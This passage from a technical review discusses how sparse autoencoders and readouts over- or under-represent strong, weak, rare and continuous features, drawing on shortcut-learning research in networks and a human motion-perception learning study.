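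Other designs limit the number of active latents instead of using a penalty. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a fixed limit is the same for every input, although some inputs contain more features than others. BatchTopK therefore applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs.

### Strong and weak features in the loss

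In the earlier ten-unit example, a dictionary with room for only one feature misses 10% of the variance if it keeps A, the feature with nine units, and 90% if it keeps B.

The penalty widens the gap. A moves the activity a distance of 3 from its average, and B moves it a distance of 1. If the dictionary has a separate latent for each value of each feature, the best activity for an A latent minimises (3 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 3 − λ/2. For a B latent, it is 1 − λ/2, or zero once λ reaches 2.

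| λ | Activity of the A latent | Activity of the B latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

The benefit of giving a feature a latent also depends on how often the feature occurs. If a feature is present in a fraction p of inputs and moves the activity a distance ℓ, giving it a latent lowers the average loss by p(ℓ − λ/2)², as long as ℓ is greater than λ/2. When λ is 1, a feature with ℓ = 1 would have to occur 25 times as often as a feature with ℓ = 3 to lower the loss by the same amount.

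This calculation considers only the loss, and trained dictionaries can depart from it. If λ is small and there are latents to spare, B will get its own latent. Training may also find a solution with a lower loss that separates neither feature. With four latents, one for each combination of A and B, only one would be active at a time, with an activity of about 3.2, whereas separate latents for A and B need a total activity of 4. Sparse autoencoders also suit features that are usually absent, but both features in this example always have a value. Experiments are needed to measure whether real dictionaries miss weak features.

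### Curve detectors again

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers, where OpenAI researchers had earlier found the curve-detecting units. Some latents closely matched the known units, and others responded to curves at orientations that no unit covered. Counting only units would have made those orientations seem underrepresented in the network. Sparse autoencoders can therefore correct an apparent imbalance, though they can also create one.

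Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The dictionary split it mainly into one latent for each orientation and a third that responds to both. In dictionaries trained with a higher sparsity penalty, the third latent became weaker and the other two became stronger. The third latent may have been an artifact of the autoencoder, but the result shows that the features found depend on the penalty. Gorton describes the work as a very early report based on examples, so it does not show how often dictionaries improve on units.

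The choice of training data may also favor strong signals. Most positions in an image, such as those in plain background, produce little activity in InceptionV1. To save computation, Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activity. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, used only the ten most active positions in each image. A feature that occurs mainly where activity is low would rarely appear in either training set.

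### Blocks of directions

Curve orientation is one continuous feature, but in *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that units and ordinary latents break it into pieces, since each responds to a narrow range of orientations. They instead built dictionaries from blocks of several directions. Only a few blocks are active for any input, but the activity inside an active block can vary freely. The size of that activity shows how strongly the feature is present, and its direction shows the feature's value.

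One 16-dimensional block that Fel and colleagues trained on InceptionV1 stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. They measured how its activity changed as a curve turned through a full circle. A pattern that repeated once per turn accounted for 59% of the variance, one that repeated twice for 18%, and one that repeated three times for 12%. They suggest that units that respond to opposite orientations draw on the pattern that repeats twice. If the unit that Gorton split is of this kind, it need not be a mixture of two separate features.

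Fel and colleagues also tested blocks on synthetic data with known features, some of them continuous. The blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each feature on average, while the best match in an ordinary TopK dictionary recovered about 53%. This comparison favours blocks because the synthetic data followed the method's assumptions. But blocks also gave a more compact description of activity in DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. The blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when 16 were available.

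### Why the number of latents is a poor measure of importance

If a continuous feature takes up many latents, researchers cannot judge its importance by counting them. For example, curve orientation might have twenty latents and the presence of a watermark only one, regardless of which influences the network's decisions more.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, calculate how an ideal dictionary would divide N latents among features. Let p_i be the fraction of inputs that contain feature i, and let L_i(n) be the loss on that feature when it has n latents. The best division minimises

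Σ p_i L_i(n_i), subject to Σ n_i = N

A feature that is either present or absent needs one latent, and adding a second does not reduce the loss. If all features are like this and equally strong, a sparse autoencoder with N latents assigns one to each of the N most common features and none to the rest. For a continuous feature, however, the loss can keep falling as extra latents divide its range more finely. A common continuous feature can therefore end up with latents that would otherwise have gone to rare features.

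Suppose the loss on every feature falls as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents assigned to that feature, and the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If β is smaller than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the total number of latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large represents only about five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common feature was continuous, and a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

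They do not know whether this happens in practice. When they trained dictionaries on artificial continuous features whose strength also varied, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. They think real features vary in this way, and if so, continuous features would take few extra latents. In InceptionV1's fifth layer, a noticeable share of their 7,680 latents had a neighbour that pointed in almost the same direction, which would be expected if the dictionary divided continuous features finely. But these neighbours could also be duplicates, which the penalty does little to prevent.

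*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that in language models, some latents covered a small part of a continuous feature, while others overlapped across much of it. Different training runs can divide the same feature differently, which may be one reason dictionaries trained on the same activity often disagree.

### How often a feature must occur

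The best evidence on feature frequency comes from synthetic data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The most common feature appeared in about one input in 16, and the rarest in about one in 316,000. They trained four autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 latents. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

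A dictionary can explain much of the variance while recovering few features because, with these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences. If a dictionary recovered features strictly in order of frequency and found 8% of them, it would have latents only for features present in at least about one input in 35. If it found 43%, the threshold would be about one in 1,100. Both thresholds would probably change with the amount of training data or the dictionary size.

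Korznikov and colleagues also tested the designs with every feature equally common, so rarity could not explain any failures. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, but the other three designs recovered almost none, even though they still explained about 67% of the variance.

A large dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model, also left out concepts the model had learned. The model could list all of London's boroughs, but researchers found latents for only about 60% of them among the dictionary's 34 million. Bozoukov notes that only about 12 million of those latents were in use, so a dictionary can miss features even when millions of its latents are unused.

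### Labelled concepts in vision models

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared latents with human labels. They used two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two sets of photographs, one of everyday scenes and one of birds labelled for attributes such as belly pattern. For each label, they searched for the group of up to three latents that best predicted it. For CLIP on the bird photographs, every dictionary design did much worse than a linear readout trained on the labels. CLIP's activity therefore contained information that no small group of latents isolated.

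They then edited photographs to change only one attribute, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off. Larger TopK dictionaries matched the bird labels better, up to 2,048 latents. But the latents' response to the edits peaked at a much smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply. Many latents in the larger dictionaries probably matched a label because they detected something else that tends to accompany the attribute.

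A linear readout is a demanding comparison because, unlike the dictionary, it learns from the labels. Dictionaries do better against other methods that don't use labels. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), sparse autoencoder latents for DINOv3 matched labelled parts of scenes better than PCA and two other methods on almost all measures. A sparse autoencoder is therefore likely to reveal more features than PCA, even if it misses some.

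Deciding what a latent stands for is also difficult. Han and colleagues inspected 100 latents in each layer of CLIP. In layer 22, about 14% fired most strongly away from the parts of the image that made them fire. One latent, which they labelled "despair", fired in the background of a picture but depended on spilled pills and a frowning face.

### Variance explained and what the network uses

A dictionary can explain most of the variance and still lose something the network needs. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports CLIP's loss when the network runs on reconstructed activity. Two of the dictionaries, one for each of the first two layers, explained 91% of the variance, but the missing 9% mattered much more in the second layer, where the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.48, compared with 0.08 in the first. The network also depends far more on the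 second layer, where deleting the activity altogether raised the loss by about 13, compared with 0.9 in the first.

How much the lost variance matters also depends on the task. Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activity more and more coarsely and tested how well readouts still worked. Classification hardly suffered until about 20% of the variance was gone, but depth estimation suffered after a loss of about 10%. A dictionary that explains 85% of the variance might therefore look complete when tested on classification but fall short on depth estimation. However, rounding affects many features at once, so the experiment does not show which ones the depth readout needed.

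*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested dictionaries on a signal with a known effect. The model, AION-1, receives images of galaxies along with maps that mark where a survey's software detected an object. Moving the mark by 25 pixels reduced the model's brightness estimate by 79%, although the image had not changed. Kendiukhov then looked for a direction in the model's activity that would reverse this reduction. The simplest candidate was the difference between the average activity with correct maps and with displaced ones.

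Directions from 15 sparse dictionaries restored between 26% and 75% of the lost brightness, and 13 of the dictionaries did worse than the simple difference. Changing only the random seed could shift the result by 18 percentage points. Dictionaries that reconstructed the activity more accurately were no better at restoring the estimate.

This shows that dictionaries can represent a causally important signal poorly, but Kendiukhov did not choose the signal for being weak. A more direct test would be to train dictionaries on the networks that Lampinen and colleagues built, which depend on a weak signal for parity.

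Variance explained can also rank dictionaries in the wrong order. In the language models studied in *ReSAE* (2026), one kind of dictionary explained less variance than the standard kind but preserved the models' predictions better when it replaced the activity of several layers at once.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies an extreme form of over-representation, mostly in language models. In many transformers, a few activation values become enormous for certain inputs, and a single principal component can account for up to 99.9% of the variance. These values help control the model's attention but often depend little on what the input is about.

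If the main component holds a share w of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. A dictionary for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main component unexplained. In DINOv2, where the main component held 96.2% of the variance, the dictionaries left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained but 34% of the rest, or 26 times the reported error.

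The dominant component also makes rankings of importance unreliable. Researchers often judge a latent's importance by deleting it and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. Delisle and Tan did this for several dictionaries they had trained on GPT-2 with different random seeds. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

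A TopK dictionary can rebuild the main component with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel one another in other directions. The limit on active latents allows both solutions, so different runs can find different ones. In the second solution, deleting one latent upsets the cancellation and damages the model's predictions. In four language models, Delisle and Tan deleted only the part of each top latent that lay outside the main component, and this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage. A large effect on the output is therefore not enough to show that a latent stands for a feature the model uses.

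One proposed solution is to remove the main component before training the dictionary and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected language models, 4% to 39.5% of the top 50 latents recurred in another run without this change, compared with 73% to 99.5% with it. The error outside the component fell by 34% in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models. Across whole dictionaries, only 44% to 68% of latents recurred, so much of each dictionary remained unstable.

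Bypassing the component helped little in DINOv2, where the error outside it fell only from 34.3% to 33.3%. Vision transformers seem to store intermediate results in background patches, which produces some of the enormous values. Adding registers to the network, which are extra slots for these results, reduced the component's share of the variance to about 4%. It also made the reported error a much better guide to the error outside the component than bypassing did.

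### Simple cues and distributed features

A sparsity penalty can also favour a simple signal over a complex one of equal total strength. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, model a behaviour such as reasoning as a fixed cue along one direction (for example, a word like "wait") plus variation spread over many directions. With an ideal dictionary of one latent per direction, the penalty reduces every activity by λ/2 and sets anything smaller to zero.

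Suppose the cue has size 1 and the variation has the same average squared size, spread evenly over 100 directions. The typical activity in each direction is then about 0.1. If λ is 0.4, the cue keeps 64% of its squared size and the variation keeps about 1%. Ma and colleagues prove that the amount of variation kept falls exponentially as the number of directions grows.

In experiments on language models, researchers selected latents that seemed to detect reasoning, then inserted a few words associated with each latent into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the inserted words activated between 45% and 90% of the latents. Many of the latents apparently responded to particular words.

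The same could happen in a vision network that represents a texture along one direction and the accompanying shape along many. But the theorem assumes a fixed dictionary. Training could produce a dictionary with a single direction for a common shape, so the effect in vision may be smaller.

### Remedies

Block dictionaries keep continuous features together, but two of the three designs that Fel and colleagues tested keep only the most active blocks, so a weak feature can be dropped when stronger ones are present, as in an ordinary TopK dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues instead group the latents of an existing dictionary by whether they tend to fire together or exclude one another. This recovered known continuous features, but it is less reliable when latents respond to several features, and it can't recover a feature the dictionary missed entirely.

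A more direct way to capture weak features that strongly affect the output is to consider that effect when choosing which latents to keep. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) does this with gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if the activity changed slightly. At the same sparsity, its reconstructions preserved language models' behaviour better than those from ordinary sparse autoencoders. The method depends on the chosen inputs and outputs, so it could still miss a feature that matters only for some other task.

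Rare features need a different approach. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trains specialised dictionaries for rare concepts in a particular domain, so researchers have to know which domain to search. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compensates for the slow learning of rare features and detected more of them in synthetic data. Neither approach directly helps with features that are common but weak, such as parity in the controlled experiments.

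Changing how much each error counts might help with weak features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that ordinary sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover all the features in synthetic data unless each feature appears in only a tiny fraction of inputs. A reweighted loss improved recovery when features appeared more often. Whitening is a stronger form of reweighting that equalises variance across directions. In Delisle and Tan's test on Qwen, it reduced the error outside the main component by 39% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its usual value.

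Some remedies aim to make the same latents recur across runs. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on total activity to TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, the proportion of top latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%. But such a penalty shrinks weak latents by a larger fraction than strong ones, as in the ten-unit example. The method in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) makes dictionaries for vision and language models more consistent across runs while keeping their latents about as useful for classification. Consistency makes it safer to rely on a particular latent, but it is not evidence that the dictionary includes every feature, because every run could miss the same weak one.

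## Experiments on later learning and generalisation

Brains and networks usually learn a new task from representations they already have. If one feature has a much stronger signal in those representations than another, a new readout may come to depend on the stronger feature even when both are equally useful for the task.

Lampinen and colleagues tested this on the networks they had trained to report an easy feature and a hard one. They trained new classifiers, some linear and some nonlinear, to predict a new label from a network's activity. Both features matched the label equally often, and each did so independently of the other. To find out how much a classifier relied on each feature, they tested it on data in which only that feature predicted the label.

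When both features were poor predictors, the classifiers relied on them about equally. As both became better predictors, the classifiers relied more on the easy feature. Linear and nonlinear classifiers gave similar results.

A likely reason is that two features that both predict the label well seldom disagree. If each matches the label 60% of the time, they disagree in 48% of examples, which provide plenty of evidence that neither feature should get more weight. If each matches the label 99% of the time, they disagree in only 2% of examples. A classifier that uses only the easy feature is then right 99% of the time and has few errors left to learn from.

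Suppose that feature A, feature B and the label always agree during training in the earlier example, where A has nine units and B has one. The smallest weights that give a correct output of a fixed size are equal for all ten units, so A contributes nine tenths of the output. If A and B later disagree, the output follows A.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive the general rule for linear readouts. The usual penalty on large weights is proportional to

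Σ v_k² / λ_k

where λ_k is the variance of principal component k and v_k is how much the readout depends on that component after rescaling it to a variance of 1. In the ten-unit example, depending on B costs nine times as much as depending on A to the same extent.

### Availability and predictivity

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A shortcut is a feature that is more available but less predictive than the one the network should use. A new readout takes the old network's activity as input, so over-representing a feature makes it more available to that readout.

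A feature's availability before training can affect whether a network comes to rely on it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images of shapes with different colours and textures. When two features both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. A linear readout of the untrained networks also recovered colour most accurately, followed by shape and then texture. Training sometimes made the neglected feature harder to recover than it had been at the start, which could be a problem if a later task needs it.

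The networks also did not always favour the better predictor. In a second experiment, the inputs were lists of zeros and ones, and a hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The network, trained on just 256 examples, favoured an easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time. On the compression account of Marty and colleagues, more data might have reversed this preference, but more data can also lead a network to learn complex cues that are unreliable elsewhere.

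It can be right to use a shortcut to some extent, since it carries information about the answer. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier. They built inputs from two hidden values:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here z_s and z_c are the values of the shortcut feature and the core feature, which is the one the network should use. w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1, and α_s and α_c set the two features' availability. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance on it.

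When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even if that feature was less predictive. For example, when the shortcut's α was 64 times as large as the core feature's, networks were biased towards the shortcut, although it was right 85% of the time and the core feature was right 90% of the time. Deeper networks had a stronger bias.

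Hermann and colleagues found the same effect with images. They trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the answer. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable guide. On Waterbirds, a set of images that place land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, the network relied on the background more than the best classifier would. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour improved accuracy on birds in the "wrong" setting. Because the experimenters altered availability directly, these results are good evidence that it affects which features a network uses.

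Their theory predicts that a wide two-layer ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger aμ, where a is the feature's availability and μ is the distance between the two classes along that feature. The network should therefore be more sensitive to a feature that is right 80% of the time than to one that is right 90% of the time once the first is more than about 1.5 times as available. This is only a rough guide because the derivation uses several approximations.

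The theory also predicts that linear networks have no availability bias, yet Lampinen and colleagues' linear classifiers clearly favoured the easy feature. One possible reason is that the theory assumes examples of the same kind hardly vary. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop this assumption. They consider data that form clusters, such as water birds on water and water birds on land. If the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin, the size of a trained linear network's output at the centre of a cluster is

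π / (π + σ²)

where π is the cluster's share of the examples and σ² is the variance within clusters. The correct size is 1. If σ² is 0.1, the output reaches 0.82 for a cluster with 45% of the examples but only 0.33 for one with 5%. If σ² is zero, it reaches 1 for both. Common combinations of features can therefore dominate even a linear network, provided that the examples vary.

### Measuring shortcuts inside a network

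Lim and colleagues also measure availability in networks trained on photographs. They use a matrix K whose entries show how much a small training step on one image would change the network's output for another. For a way of labelling the images with +1 and −1, written as a list g, availability is

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

Availability (A) is large when a training step on one image improves the network's predictions for other images with the same label, so the network learns that labelling quickly. In a pretrained ResNet-18, shortcut labels had higher availability than the correct labels on both Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender. But Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the result shows that the labels the network tended to predict were easy to learn. It doesn't show that the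 measure can identify an unknown shortcut in advance.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of models that control robots from camera images and instructions, uses a more direct measure. When the instruction calls for one task but the image contains a cue that usually accompanies another, the study measures whether the model's activity is closer to its average activity for the instructed task or for the task associated with the cue. Across 21 combinations of model and camera viewpoint, this measure correlated strongly with how much the models' behaviour followed the cue rather than the instruction.

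### Retraining the readout

If a network represents the core feature but its readout makes little use of it, retraining only the readout may be enough. General changes to training can fail to fix the problem. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* describes experiments by Shah and colleagues in which networks still relied entirely on the handwritten digit despite the use of larger networks, ensembles and training on deliberately altered images.

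Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining a network's last layer on held-out examples often reduces its reliance on shortcuts. They varied the share of held-out examples that went against the shortcut, such as water birds on land. Retraining helped when this share was larger than in the original training set, and generally did not help when it was the same. The improvement therefore comes mainly from the larger share of these examples. However, researchers usually need to know what the shortcut is before they can build a balanced set.

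Whitening, which equalises variance across directions, does not require this knowledge. Holstege and colleagues whitened the last-layer activity of a ResNet-50 before training a linear readout. On Waterbirds, whitening raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on whichever combination of bird and background the readout handled worst. It also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on a text benchmark. Combining whitening with retraining on balanced data gave a further improvement only on Waterbirds.

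Whitening can amplify noise, as it can in comparisons of brains with networks. Holstege and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting their estimates of the variances. A readout can also learn from the labels which directions to ignore. But whitening can't separate two features that always agree in the training data, because the activity then varies along a single direction for both. It also weakens every strong feature, including those the readout should use.

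### Expanding and contracting motion in people

Laamerad and colleagues studied how people learn to tell expanding dot patterns from contracting ones. In monkeys, most MST neurons prefer expansion. If the same is true of people, a simple readout might treat the two patterns differently.

Fifty-six observers took part, none with experience of such experiments. Some dots in each pattern moved outward or inward together, while the rest moved in random directions. Reducing the share of dots that moved together, known as the coherence, made the task harder. The experimenters assigned each observer to patterns lasting 150, 350 or 500 milliseconds. Observers took a test of 490 trials, trained for nine daily sessions of 500 trials, and then took the test again. During training, coherence fell after correct answers and rose after errors, which kept the task difficult.

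At all three durations, training reduced the coherence people needed to answer accurately. The table shows the groups' average biases. A negative number means people tended to report contraction, and a positive number means they tended to report expansion.

| Duration | Observers | Bias before training | Bias after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 20 | −0.26 | −0.15 |
| 350 ms | 19 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
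| 500 ms | 17 | −0.14 | +0.14 |

All three groups initially favoured contraction, the under-represented motion. After training, the 150 ms group still favoured contraction, the 350 ms group had no significant bias and the 500 ms group favoured expansion.

The initial bias is the firmer result because it appeared in three separate groups. The changes with training were only just significant at 350 ms (p = 0.048) and 500 ms (p = 0.032), and not significant at 150 ms. Laamerad and colleagues compared other measures of learning between the groups but not the changes in bias, so it is less certain that duration determined how the bias changed. People got feedback on whether each answer was correct in the first test but not in the second, which could have affected their biases.

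### Why people favoured the under-represented motion

Suppose that expansion activates 80 neurons and contraction activates 20, and that a readout adds up all the activity. At full strength, the sums are 80 and 20, so an observer who reports expansion above a criterion of 50 and contraction below it is always right. At half strength, the sums are 40 and 10, so the observer reports contraction for both patterns. In effect, the observer only detects expansion and reports contraction whenever the evidence for expansion is too weak.

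The table compares this readout with two others. The second readout subtracts the contraction neurons' activity from the expansion neurons' activity. The third does the same but gives each contraction neuron four times as much weight, to make up for their smaller number. Each cell gives the result for expansion, then contraction.

| Strength of pattern | Sum | Difference | Reweighted difference |
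|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 80, 20 | 80, −20 | 80, −80 |
| Half | 40, 10 | 40, −10 | 40, −40 |
| Quarter | 20, 5 | 20, −5 | 20, −20 |

With the reweighted difference, a criterion of zero works equally well at every strength and favours neither answer. With the sum, the best criterion depends on the strength. An observer who trains on quarter-strength patterns might lower the criterion to 12.5, halfway between the sums for expansion (20) and contraction (5). Full-strength contraction then gives a sum of 20, so the observer reports expansion. The same strategy can therefore produce a contraction bias for patterns weaker than those the observer is used to and an expansion bias for stronger ones.

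Laamerad and colleagues tested these ideas in a small network in which 80% of the sensory neurons preferred expansion. They first trained it on highly coherent motion, to represent everyday vision, and then on weak motion, to represent the nine sessions. They imitated the shorter durations by scaling down the coherence. The learning rules differed in what they allowed training to change:

- **Every readout weight and the criterion.** This rule is optimal for the task. It produced no bias either before or after the training on weak motion, unlike the human observers.
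- **Only the criterion, applied to the sum.** This rule produced the initial contraction bias. After further training, it reproduced the human pattern of contraction bias at the shortest duration, no bias at the middle one and expansion bias at the longest.
- **Only the criterion, applied to the difference.** This rule did not produce the expansion bias. The table suggests why: contraction always gives a negative result, so it never exceeds a positive criterion.
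- **The gain of each group of neurons.** This rule multiplies the responses of all expansion neurons by one number and those of all contraction neurons by another. It also reproduced the human pattern.

When equal numbers of neurons preferred each motion, both patterns gave the same total, so the network learned nothing by adjusting the criterion on the sum. The unequal numbers therefore both made the simple strategy possible and caused its errors.

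Adjusting a single number, the criterion, is enough to fit the human results. Changing the gains fits them too, so the data do not show that people learn by adjusting the criterion. Longer training could distinguish the two rules, because in the simulations it led to an expansion bias at every duration under the gain rule but not under the criterion rule. The match is only moderately strong evidence for either rule, because the researchers chose the coherence ranges, duration scaling and training length. Lampinen and colleagues cite the study as a case of learning by reweighting features, but the rule that reweighted individual neurons was one of those that failed.

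### Home testing and evidence from monkeys

The observers used their own computers, and their screens had to refresh at least 30 times a second. At that minimum rate, a 150 ms pattern would last only four or five frames, and each dot only about two. Laamerad and colleagues argue that equipment differences affected all the groups and so should not have caused systematic differences between them. But a slow screen would degrade the shortest patterns most, so it could exaggerate the effect of duration. It would less easily explain why the 500 ms group switched from a contraction bias to an expansion bias.

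The model's figure of 80% comes from recordings in monkeys, and nobody recorded from the observers' MST. The contraction bias could have another cause, such as a habit of choosing one answer when unsure. A useful control would be to train people on two patterns that MST represents about equally, perhaps clockwise and anticlockwise rotation. If unequal numbers of neurons cause the bias, the bias should disappear with these patterns.

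The results may also depend on the task. Expansion and contraction are opposites, so looking for one is usually enough to tell them apart, but this strategy would work less well for two similar spirals. In an experiment by Szpiro and colleagues, mentioned by Laamerad and colleagues, practice at discriminating orientations strengthened a bias people already had. In the mouse experiments described earlier, however, long practice removed the advantage for cardinal gratings, so training does not always preserve the effects of an imbalance.

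### The same error in a network

In a 2024 blog post, Bakhtiari, who co-wrote the human study, looked for the same error in a simplified version of Lampinen and colleagues' later-classifier experiment. Bakhtiari trained a classifier on data in which the easy and hard features both predicted the label well, so it relied mainly on the easy one. Bakhtiari then tested it on data in which both features predicted the label poorly. The classifier's answers shifted towards the label that normally went with the absence of the easy feature, much as people had reported contraction when the motion was weak.

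The simulation shows that the error can occur in an artificial network, but the two tests are not equivalent. Reducing coherence weakens the neurons' response to a pattern, whereas reducing predictivity makes a feature accompany the label less often and can leave the feature's signal at full strength. Adding noise to the classifier's inputs, or shrinking the signals for both features, would match the coherence test more closely. The blog post also covers only one small task, so it does not show how common the error is in larger vision networks.

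### Benefits of relying on strong features

Relying on an over-represented feature often works well. In the example with 80 and 20 neurons, a criterion of 50 gives the right answer for every contracting pattern and for every expanding pattern above 62.5% of full strength. Bakhtiari points out that very weak signals are fairly rare in everyday life. An observer who mostly sees clear motion would make few mistakes with this strategy.

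A new criterion is also easy to learn because it is one number rather than a weight for every neuron, and people can often adjust it within a single session. Laamerad and colleagues suggest that training programmes for people with impaired vision might use existing imbalances to speed up learning, although the effects might not last as long as those of slower training.

Noise is another reason why a readout should rely more on the stronger feature. In the ten-unit example, independent noise causes many more errors on B than on A, so if the two predict the answer equally well, a readout should give most of its weight to A. Hermann and colleagues' comparison with the best possible classifier accounts for how well each feature predicts the answer, but a fair test of a noisy brain would also have to account for how reliably its neurons signal each feature.

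A strong feature can also be the right one to use. Holstege and colleagues suggest that whitening may have failed to help on the text benchmark because the supposed shortcut, the presence of a negation word, is sometimes needed to judge how two sentences are related. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks did best with a stronger or weaker preference for simple functions depending on the task.
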